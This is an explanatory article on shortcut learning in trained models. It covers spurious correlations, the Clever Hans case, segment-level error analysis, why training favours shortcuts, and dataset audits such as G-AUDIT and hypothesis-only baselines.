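# Shortcuts in trained models and how error analysis by segment detects them

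## What a shortcut is and why an average score hides it

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data by using a cue outside the intended task, and fails when that cue no longer accompanies the right answer. The usual example is an image classifier, a program trained on labelled pictures to name what a picture shows, that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach. If most cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a classifier that looks for grass will score well without having learned much about cows.

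The example of cows on beaches comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which reports results for a few photographs run through the commercial service Clarifai. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the opposite mistake, in which a classifier may label a lush, hilly landscape with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep. The paper groups many failures of this sort under the term "shortcut learning".

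### Relevant features and spurious correlations

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) gives the most careful definition of a shortcut. Every example in a dataset has many features, which can be raw pixels or things a person would name, such as the colour of a wing. A task maps some of these (the input features) to others (the target features, usually a single label). The relevant input features are the ones the intended solution uses. A function *c*(*f*, *y*), with values from 0 to 1, measures how closely an input feature *f* and a target *y* go together in the data. Their correlation is spurious if *f* is not a relevant feature. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

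The running example is a classifier that must sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds by the bird's appearance. The bird's own traits are the relevant features, which much of the literature calls core features. The water behind the bird is irrelevant but correlates with the label. If a model relies on the water, or someone suspects that it does, the water is the shortcut cue.

A spurious correlation in the data becomes a shortcut only if the trained model uses it. *UNMASK* (2026), a work on text classifiers, states that a model may use only some of the attributes that correlate spuriously with the label. Finding grass behind nine cows in ten is therefore a reason to suspect that a classifier relies on the grass, but it doesn't prove it.

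Other definitions are narrower, which matters in borderline cases. A survey, *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a spurious correlation can be perfect, with a coefficient of one. They seem clearly right, since a perfect correlation is the kind a model is most likely to rely on. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if, in training but not in deployment, it adds information about the answer beyond what the core feature gives. This definition captures the change that causes the harm, but it can miss features that a model relies on. If a bird's species completely determines its label, the water adds no information beyond the species, in training or afterwards, so the definition does not count it as spurious. A model may still rely on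 the water, and the broader definition covers that case.

Some of these correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do, so even a perfectly fair sample of bird photographs would show the correlation. Steinmann and colleagues call such correlations world-induced. They call others sampling-induced, because the way the data was collected created them. In their example, every waterbird picture happens to carry a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. Careless web scraping, faulty measurement, or an attacker who plants the correlation on purpose can produce this second kind. Better sampling would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water. Geirhos and colleagues warn that making a dataset larger by some orders of magnitude does not remove such opportunities for shortcuts either.

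### Spurious for which task?

Which features count as shortcuts depends on the task, so we have to define the task before we can identify shortcuts. If the task were to name the bird's habitat, the water would be a core feature and the bird would be the spurious one, even though the pictures and correlations would be the same.

Statistics avoids this dependence by defining a correlation as spurious if it is not causal, meaning that it arises by chance or because a third variable drives both. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, show why this definition does not fit what machine learning researchers care about. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, yet a model that predicted tides from moonlight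 might do fairly well. Bell and Wang read a sample of the research literature and found very few papers that used a causal definition. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was socially harmful, or was one a human would not use.

One of these objections can apply without the other. A classifier might tell cows from camels by a pattern in the hide too fine for humans to see and still work on any beach, so it would be odd to call that pattern a shortcut. The definition at the start of this section therefore requires both a cue outside the task and failure when the cue changes.

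### Clever Hans

The classic case is Hans, a horse that performed in Germany in the early twentieth century and answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping his hoof. In 1904 an official commission found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied the conditions and reported the results in *Clever Hans* (1911). Hans got 98% of 42 tests right when the questioner knew which number was on the card in front of the horse, but 8% of 49 when the questioner did not. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89% of the tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not.

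Hans was watching people's heads. A questioner bent forward slightly to watch the hoof and then, without meaning to, jerked their head up very slightly when the taps reached the expected number. Pfungst confirmed this by producing the cue himself. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent over until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20.

Pfungst's first blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could be sure whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans got 72% of those doubtful tests right, but only 24% of the 25 in which he certainly hadn't seen the questioner. His owner counted the doubtful tests as unseen. Combining the two groups gives an "unseen" score of about 53%, which makes Hans appear able to do a fair amount of arithmetic on his own.

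"Clever Hans" is now a common name for shortcut behaviour in models. The parallel is close because the questioner knew the answer in ordinary performances, so the cue was nearly always present and the horse's average score was very high.

### What the average leaves out

Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels. Nine in ten cows stand on grass, and nine in ten camels stand on sand. One model uses only the ground to classify each photograph, labeling grass as cow and sand as camel. A second model ignores the ground and misclassifies one animal in ten on either ground.

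| Segment | Photographs | Right, background model | Right, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| Camel on sand | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| Cow on sand | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Camel on grass | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

Both models have an accuracy of 90%. Nobody looking at the bottom row could tell them apart.

Each of the upper rows is a segment, a set of examples that share an attribute (here, a combination of animal and ground). The cue points to the right answer in the first two rows, the aligned examples, and to the wrong one in the next two, the conflicting examples. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the segment where a model does worst, is 0% for the background model and 90% for the other. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) makes the same comparison in terms of error. It forms a group for every pairing of label and cue, then subtracts the average error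 from the error in the worst group. The gap is 90 percentage points for the background model and zero for the other.

Switching to another summary statistic, such as the AUC, does not reveal the shortcut. The AUC, common in medicine, is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With cows as the positive cases, the background model has an AUC of 0.9 over the whole set but 0.5 among the photographs taken on grass, because it gives them all the same score.

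The segments are slightly different for a model that has to say whether an object is present. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorts images by whether they contain the object and whether they contain its usual background. Images with the background but not the object show whether the model reports objects that aren't there. Images with the object but not its usual background show whether the model misses objects in unfamiliar settings, such as a cow on a beach.

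This analysis assumes that someone has labelled the background of each picture. Often nobody has, and the segment where the model does badly is hidden inside the class "cow", which researchers call hidden stratification. Methods that search for such segments often use embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents its inputs. Similar inputs have similar embeddings, so cows on sand may well form a cluster even if nobody thought to look for one.

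Large modern models can also score well on average and badly on one segment. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested 15 models that answer questions about images. In a typical example of a misleading cue, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunshine, and the umbrella suggests rain. OpenAI's o3 answered 85.5% of ordinary questions correctly and 50% of those about synthetic images with a misleading cue, where guessing would have got about 41% right. These figures do not show how common such cues are, because the researchers started from questions that an older model, GPT-4o, had got wrong, and kept only cues that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. The three did not include o3, so the researchers did not choose the cues for their effect on it.

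### Why a random split does not help

Developers normally shuffle their data, train a model on one part and test it on the rest. This test catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because shuffling leaves the same correlation in both parts. If grass lies behind 90% of the cows in the training data, it lies behind roughly 90% of the cows in the test data. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) lists this practice among the reasons why shortcuts go unnoticed.

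Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example by training a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three work well on held-back images with the same layout, so no one can tell from the score which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned position.

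The held-back images with the old layout are in-distribution data, meaning they come from the same source as the training data. The rearranged images are out-of-distribution data, from a different source or population. Testing on out-of-distribution data exposes a shortcut only if the data differ in the feature the shortcut uses. Geirhos and colleagues note that randomising the size of the shapes would defeat a rule that counts pixels. A network that used position would still pass.

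A randomly split test set can reveal a shortcut only if the correlation has exceptions. The cow and camel table has some, so the held-back data contain 100 photographs that break the correlation, and scoring them separately will reveal the problem. The star and moon images have no exceptions, so no way of dividing that test set would help, and the only remedy is to find or make new images.

### Other reasons for a bad segment

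A high error rate in a segment does not prove that the model uses a shortcut. The training data may contain too few examples of that kind for the model to learn from, the cases may be inherently harder, or the labels may be wrong. If a fifth of the labels in a segment are wrong, a model that gets every case right will score only 80% there.

A shortage of examples is hard to rule out as the cause of the errors, because examples that conflict with a shortcut are rare almost by definition. It helps to compare them with an equally rare segment that has no misleading cue. If a classifier recognizes cows on snow but labels equally rare cows on sand as camels, rarity alone is a poor explanation. Wrong labels are easier to rule out, at least in principle, because someone can recheck a sample by hand.

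When a classifier makes more errors on some pictures, it can be hard to rule out that those pictures are harder to classify, as the main experiment of Beery and colleagues shows. They trained classifiers on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras and tested them at the same camera locations and at new ones. The error was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Many of the pictures are dark or blurred, or show half an animal behind a bush, and biologists sometimes need the neighbouring frames to identify it. Beery and colleagues checked whether a different mix of species could explain the gap, but the overall mix was similar. They also cropped the pictures to the animal, which removes most of the scenery, and the errors dropped to 8.14% and 19.56%. This roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but the error at new locations was still more than double the error at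 familiar ones. Background probably explains part of the failure, but lighting, camera type and viewing angle also change between locations, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

The kind of error a model makes is better evidence of a shortcut than the number of errors. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), which studies robot-control models that follow spoken or written instructions, pairs tasks with visual cues that accompanied other tasks in training. It counts how often the model attempts the task the cue suggests instead of the instructed one. A confused robot should fail in many different ways, so one that keeps attempting the task the cue suggests is probably following the cue.

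The model may also lack the skill altogether. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, start from a picture of a three-legged peacock. Asked how many legs are visible, models often answer two. They may be unable to count legs, or what they know about birds may override what they see. The researchers put 16 worked examples into the prompt without retraining the models. Across five kinds of task, the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, rose by 27.2 percentage points on pictures that conflict with what models learned in training, like the peacock, and by 2.9 points on pictures that match it. Sixteen examples are unlikely to teach a model to see, so it must already have had much of the ability. The results for counting were the least clear of the five. The examples improved accuracy on the altered animals but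 lowered it by 6.3 points on the normal ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to a weak underlying ability to count, so a shortcut and a missing skill can both cause errors in the same segment.

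## How training produces shortcuts

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that turn its input into an answer, to reduce its errors on the training data. The procedure has no information about which features belong to the task, so it puts weight on any cue that helps reduce those errors, and this can happen quickly.

### One step of training

Let the label *y* be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The core feature, the bird's appearance, equals *y* in every example. The cue, the background, equals 2*y* in 95% of examples and −2*y* in the other 5%. A linear model multiplies the core feature by a weight *w*₁ and the cue by a weight *w*₂, adds the results, and predicts "waterbird" if the total is positive. It could classify every example correctly using the core feature alone.

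Both weights start at zero. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes them in the direction that most quickly lowers the loss, a numerical measure of error. All examples contribute equally to the first step, so each weight moves in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label. That average is 1 for the core feature and 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.8 for the cue.

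With weights of 1 and 1.8, a waterbird on water scores 1 + 3.6 = 4.6. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 3.6 = −2.6, so the model classifies it as a landbird. A smaller step would shrink both scores but change neither classification. The model is now right on 95% of the examples and wrong on every conflicting one. The cue's strength matters as well as its frequency. If the cue took the values ±1 instead of ±2, the weights would be 1 and 0.9, and the waterbird on land would score 0.1, just high enough to be classified correctly.

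Long training changes the result. Once the aligned examples have high scores, they add little to the loss, and most of what remains comes from the conflicting examples. With the logistic loss, a common choice for classification, gradient descent on data like these approaches, up to scale, the maximum-margin solution, which is the smallest weights that put every training example on the correct side by at least 1. Aligned examples require *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ ≥ 1, and conflicting ones require *w*₁ − 2*w*₂ ≥ 1. Adding the two gives *w*₁ ≥ 1, so the smallest weights that satisfy both are *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 0, which give the cue no weight.

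In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) start from a general version of this example to explain why real classifiers rely on backgrounds even where the animal's shape is enough to determine the label. They trace the reliance to two properties of the training data, which they call statistical skew and geometric skew.

### Statistical skew

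Statistical skew comes from the number of aligned examples. In the worked example, the cue's weight settles near 0.74, where the pull of the many aligned examples balances that of the few conflicting ones. The core weight keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of training time *t*, so the cue's share of the score shrinks like 1/ln *t*. Halving that share requires squaring the training time, so any real training run stops long before the cue's influence disappears. Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds of the same 1/ln *t* form for a wider class of tasks, with a factor that grows as the correlation gets stronger.

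The weight left on the cue may do no harm until the cue gets stronger. With a core weight of 3 and a cue weight of 0.74, a waterbird on land scores about 1.5, so the model classifies it correctly. If the background were three times as strong, the bird would score about −1.4 and the model would misclassify it.

To test this in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset that contained every image twice, once with an aligned cue and once with a conflicting one. They then duplicated the aligned copies until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the maximum-margin solution stays the same. Yet networks trained on the dataset with duplicates performed worse when the cue's strength and its correlation with the label changed, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes.

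### Geometric skew

Even with unlimited training, a model may keep using the cue if some examples are harder than others. Suppose the core feature is only 0.2*y* in some aligned examples, perhaps because reeds hide half the bird, but equals *y* in all the conflicting ones. A model that ignores the background needs a core weight of 5 to give the half-hidden birds a margin of 1. Weights of about 1.67 on the core feature and 0.67 on the cue give every example a margin of at least 1 and are much smaller, so the maximum-margin solution uses the cue. This solution classifies all the training data correctly but misclassifies a half-hidden waterbird on land, a combination absent from training, with a score of 0.33 − 0.67 ≈ −0.33.

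When a cue matches the label in far more examples than it conflicts with, separating the conflicting examples by core features alone is likely to take smaller weights than separating all the examples. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to separate image data grow with the number of examples, and they suspect that larger samples contain more hard cases. Let *r* be the size of the weights needed for the conflicting examples divided by the size needed for all the examples, using only core features in both cases. For a cue with values ±1, they prove that its weight in the maximum-margin solution lies between 1 − 2√*r* and 1/*r* − 1. If *r* is 0.04, the cue gets a weight of at least 0.6, so reversing it takes at least 1.2 off a margin that may be only 1, which would misclassify the example. If *r* is close to 1, the cue gets almost no weight.

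These proofs cover linear models and tasks in which the core features determine the label perfectly. A lack of information in the core features therefore can't explain the shortcut, which makes the result stronger in one respect. Real core features are often noisy, which can also lead a model to use the cue.

### Memorised exceptions and larger models

A model with enough spare capacity can learn a rule that fits most of its training data and memorise the exceptions. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect of this memorisation by adding random features, unique to each example, to a setup much like the one above. Without the random features, the model first used the cue and later moved to the core feature to fit the conflicting examples. When they were added, the model used them to memorise the conflicting examples instead. Its training loss fell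 to zero, which left no errors to push it towards the core feature, and it failed on new conflicting examples.

Whether a model learns to follow the cue or the core feature depends partly on how many exceptions each has in the training data. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 training examples conflict with the cue, and that noise makes the core feature misleading in 100. A model then has to memorise 50 examples if it follows the cue and 100 if it follows the core feature. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) argues that very large models favour the rule with fewer exceptions, because each memorised example makes the weights larger.

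Sagawa and colleagues used two datasets common in this research. Waterbirds contains images of waterbirds and land birds pasted onto photographs of water or land, with 95% of each class on the matching background. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair, which is much more common among the women in these pictures. The researchers gave extra weight to rare groups so that each combination of label and cue, such as blond men, counted equally in training. On CelebA, the smallest network had an error of 25.6% on test images from its worst group. The largest networks made no training errors and had a lower average test error than the smallest, but they got over 60% of their worst group wrong.

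Without extra weight on rare groups, the worst-group error was poor at every model size, including the smallest. Reweighting helped small models, but the benefit disappeared in larger ones. Once a model can fit every example, reweighting no longer changes the solution that long training approaches, because an example's weight does not affect the margin required for that example.

Discarding examples in which the cue matches the label worked better, because the model then gains no advantage from using the cue. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the best small network trained on all the data.

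Stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights, also helped the worst group in their large models. But *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) shows that it can have the opposite effect. In linear regression with enough data to determine the weights, a model with no penalty learns no spurious correlation on average. Adding a penalty makes the model rely on the spurious cue, and this reliance is still rising at the penalty that gives the lowest ordinary test error. So a developer who tunes a model on a random split may select for a shortcut.

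How much a model specialises in its dominant segments depends on how many conflicting examples its training data contains. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on versions of Waterbirds that differed only in the share of conflicting examples. The table gives the models' accuracy on test images showing the same birds on both backgrounds.

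| Conflicting share in training | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 83% | 84% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 99% | 78% | 91% | 46% |
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 94% | 22% |

The birds are the same, so the gaps can't be explained by some birds being harder to classify. Accuracy on waterbirds over water rises as the conflicting examples disappear, so the segment that most developers would look at improves while accuracy on the other falls sharply. The bottom row also shows that the network learned something about birds, since it would have scored 0% on the conflicting images if it had used only the background.

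### Simple cues and cues that are easy to extract

Neural networks tend to learn simple functions rather than complex ones, which is called simplicity bias. This bias is often helpful, and *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites a large body of work that links it to good performance on new data. But it produces a shortcut when the simplest rule that fits most of the data uses the wrong feature.

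*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The description's length is the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the number needed to correct its errors. Suppose a rule about the background takes 100 bits to state and is wrong 5% of the time, while a rule about birds takes 1,000 bits and is never wrong. Correcting the background rule takes about 0.29 bits per example, so it gives the shorter description up to about 3,100 examples, after which the bird rule does. More data can therefore eliminate a simple shortcut if the cue has exceptions. The same reasoning implies that a small dataset can protect against a complicated cue, perhaps the faint signature of a hospital's scanner, because stating the rule takes more bits than it saves.

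Simplicity is hard to measure in a photograph. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) instead separate a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They generated data in which the core feature predicted the label 90% of the time, then varied the predictivity and scale of a second feature. When the second feature was 85% predictive but 64 times as large, networks relied on it more than the statistically best classifier would. This bias toward the more available feature was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it, which fits the worked example, where a linear model eventually stops using even a strong cue.

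In images, larger features can be more available to a model. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the class, and ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape's colour even when it predicted the class less reliably. On Waterbirds, enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background or removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on images where the bird and background indicated different classes. Birds usually fill less of a photograph than their surroundings do, which may explain much of why models rely on backgrounds.

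The area a cue covers can't fully explain why a network learns it. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed a single pixel in each CIFAR-10 training image, using the same position and colour throughout a class. Training on these images cut ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered ones from 94.01% to 15.56%, where guessing would give 10%. The researchers chose pixels that stood out strongly and consistently, and the cue matched the class in every training image, so the network could fit its training data without learning what any of the objects looked like.

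*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) gives a more general account, which splits a network's output into components that training learns at different speeds. With squared error as the loss, the worked example has two such components. One puts about 2.1 times as much weight on the cue as on the core feature, and training learns it about 31 times as fast as the other.

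Lim and colleagues also find that large clusters of similar examples keep more influence after training. In a simple linear case, a cluster's direction gets a weight of π*m*/(*v* + π*m*²), where π is the cluster's share of the data, *m* its distance from the origin and *v* the average variance within clusters. With *m* = 1 and *v* = 0.5, a cluster holding 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one holding 5% gets 0.09. If *v* were 0, both would get 1. The imbalance persists under a penalty designed to stop models from maximising the margin, so maximising the margin can't be the only cause of shortcuts.

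### Where a network encodes the cue

If a network memorises its exceptions, some part of it should matter more for those examples than for the rest. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for such parts in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. Switching off up to three neurons (here, whole channels) changed training accuracy by up to 11.96 percentage points in the conflicting groups and by at most 2.15 in the aligned ones. The neurons that mattered most were spread over several early layers.

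You and colleagues also report that accuracy on conflicting test images stayed fairly stable, as we would expect if the neurons stored particular training examples. This helps answer a possible objection that the conflicting groups are fragile anyway. In training, the network classified only 48% and 70% of the images in the two conflicting groups correctly, against more than 97% in the aligned groups, so any damage might make it misclassify more of them.

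Le and colleagues looked for the cue itself. Their neuron spurious score measures how much of the image region that activates a neuron lies inside the cue. For each image, a method called Grad-CAM produces a heatmap of the pixels that influence the neuron, and a threshold turns the heatmap into a region. The score is the fraction of that region covered by a hand-drawn mask of the cue, averaged over a set of images. For neuron *i* and *N* images,

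*s*ᵢ = (1/*N*) Σⱼ (|*b*ᵢⱼ ∩ *m*ⱼ| / |*b*ᵢⱼ|),

where *b*ᵢⱼ is the neuron's region in image *j*, *m*ⱼ is the mask, and the bars count pixels. A score of 1 means that the neuron responds only to the cue.

Researchers scored the neurons in the last layer of ResNet-18 using photographs of skin lesions, in which coloured patches appear beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. The scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Some neurons responded mainly to the patch, some mainly to the lesion, and many switched between the two from image to image. Disconnecting the neurons that scored above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant lesions with an added patch only from 37% to 40%. Refitting the last layer on balanced data raised that accuracy to 71%, but the average score only fell from 0.40 to 0.39. The refitted model apparently still encodes the patch but combines the neurons' outputs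 differently.

Pruning connections throughout the network gave a similar accuracy, 73%, and cut the average score to 0.18. In another pruning experiment, however, removing the parts that encoded the patch also lowered accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch, from 57% to about 49%. Some connections evidently served both the cue and the core feature.

A low score does not show that a model is free of the shortcut. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (a network that compares all parts of an image with one another), had an average score of 0.23 on the skin images, well below ResNet-18's 0.40. Yet it recognised only 16% of the malignant lesions in images with a patch. Its neurons responded to wide areas of the image, which lowers the score when the cue is small. A large cue can raise the score misleadingly. If the background fills 80% of a photograph, a neuron that responds equally to every part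 of the picture still scores 0.8.

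## Checking the data for cues that give away the label

A developer can look for possible shortcuts before training a model, because a model can use a cue only if the cue helps predict the label and can be detected in the input. Suppose one photographer took most of the cow pictures. An image classifier can't use the photographer's name if it appears only in a spreadsheet, but it can use a slight blue tint that the photographer's camera gives every picture.

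G-AUDIT, a procedure from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, measures both conditions for each attribute in a dataset's records, such as a patient's age or the year a photograph was taken. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) calls the first condition utility and the second detectability. Attributes that score high on both are the first to investigate.

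### Measuring utility and detectability

Utility is the mutual information between an attribute *A* and the label *Y*:

MI(*A*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *A*).

Here *H*(*Y*) is the entropy of the label, which measures uncertainty in bits, and *H*(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the earlier set of cow and camel photographs, the two animals are equally common, so *H*(*Y*) is 1 bit. The ground matches the animal 90% of the time, so *H*(*Y* | *A*) is about 0.47 bits and the ground's utility is about 0.53 bits. G-AUDIT also normalises the result and corrects it for chance, since an attribute with many values can appear predictive by accident.

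To measure detectability, G-AUDIT splits the data into parts and predicts the attribute in each part from the input, using a separate model trained on the other parts. Detectability is the mutual information between the true attribute and these predictions, written *Â*.

The label can distort this measurement. Suppose clinic staff add a note to the files of 80% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones. The photographs don't show the note, but a network that recognises malignancy can guess correctly 80% of the time whether a file has one. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Data AUDIT*, a forerunner of G-AUDIT, by inventing an artefact. They left the skin images unchanged and randomly recorded some as having the artefact, choosing malignant lesions more often. When the link to malignancy was reasonably strong, networks "detected" the artefact well above chance.

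The remedy is to ask how well the network predicts the attribute among images with the same label:

CMI(*Â*; *A* | *Y*) = *H*(*Â* | *Y*) − *H*(*Â* | *A*, *Y*).

By this measure, every confidence interval for the invented artefact included zero. G-AUDIT controls for the label by training a separate attribute predictor for each label.

This correction suits cases where the label affects the input, as when a disease changes how skin looks, but it can mislead where the input affects the label. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of patients who may die of either trauma or disease. Among those who died, patients without trauma are more likely to have had a disease, even if trauma and disease are unrelated in the whole population. Controlling for death would create a link between the two, so G-AUDIT omits the correction in such cases. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which case applies,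 or run the audit both ways.

### Results on images, text and tables

Drenkow and colleagues audited ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images, for the task of telling malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
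| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image dimensions rank above every attribute of the patient. The researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions before the audit, so the network couldn't read the original height directly. They suggest that the original height and width indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. Skin colour is fairly detectable but has no utility, so a model gains nothing from using it to guess the diagnosis. The model could still do worse on some skin colours for another reason, such as a shortage of examples.

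In a balanced dataset, a utility of 0.05 corresponds to a two-valued attribute that matches the label about 63% of the time. To estimate the possible harm, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images, varied how closely it followed the label, and trained a model on each version. They then tested the models on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong label. At the utilities in the top rows of the table, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This drop approximates an upper bound, since the mark was perfectly detectable and every test image conflicted with it, which would be rare in a real clinic.

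The ranking of cues can change with the dataset. Pavlak and colleagues audited HAM10000, another skin-lesion collection, and ranked the source of the image first, skin colour second, and rulers third, though rulers had worried earlier researchers.

For text, Drenkow and colleagues used 5,201 excerpts from medical records, each containing a word such as "claims" or "refused" with ten words on either side. The task was to decide whether the language stigmatised the patient. In two of the three subtasks, one on compliance and one on appearance or demeanour, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. Race and sex may still matter, because a model that recognises the specialty also learns something about them. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

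The third dataset held 34,386 records from intensive care, with 40 features for predicting death. A missing temperature was among the most detectable attributes, because the records marked it with a negative number. Ventilator use was also highly detectable. A doctor might well accept ventilator use as a core feature, because patients on ventilators tend to be sicker, but object to a model that relies on missing entries. G-AUDIT can't make this distinction, and Drenkow and colleagues leave it to experts. Detectability agreed with a check on a trained model. Its rank correlation with how well a simple classifier recovered each attribute from the model's internal features was between 0.75 and 0.92, depending on the type of model used to measure detectability.

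G-AUDIT's biggest weakness is that it covers only recorded attributes. If nobody recorded which clinic took each photograph, the audit can flag the clinic only indirectly, through a recorded attribute that correlates with it, such as image height. The audit also scores attributes one at a time, so it can miss two attributes that predict the label only in combination.

### Partial-input baselines

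Another kind of audit needs no list of attributes. The auditor removes a part of the input that the task should require, then checks whether a model can still predict the label better than chance. If it can, the remaining input contains cues to the label.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the usual procedure. The tester chooses which part of the input to keep, removes the rest from every training and test example, trains a model from scratch on the reduced training set, and scores it on the reduced test set. The tester then checks whether it beats a model that always gives the most common label.

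The best-known results come from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The hypothesis alone should reveal little about the label. Yet in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the word counts and word pairs in the hypotheses, and it got 67.0% right on SNLI, a large dataset of this kind, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a more varied successor, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

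Paid workers introduced the clues when they read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For a contradiction, they often wrote "nobody" or "no", or said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts nearly any activity. For an entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer because workers added a reason or a purpose. Researchers call such traces annotation artefacts. The instructions may have encouraged some of them, since the example of an entailment contained "animals" and "outdoors", which both became typical of that label.

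Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. On six of the ten, their model, which never saw the premise, scored higher than always guessing the most common label. On one of those six it scored 86.6%, while the best published result from models that saw both sentences was 80.6%.

The problem remains when language models write the sentences. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on datasets that language models wrote. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so the models' sentences may share cues that differ from SNLI's.

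### Learned patterns and prior knowledge

A model trained on much of the internet can answer some questions about a picture without seeing it or relying on clues in the dataset. For example, it can estimate a refrigerator's height because most refrigerators are about the same height. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*, separate this prior knowledge from patterns in the test itself. They first score a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, without further training. They then train it on the text and answers of most of the test questions and score it on the rest. They repeat this, holding out different questions each time, until they have scored every question.

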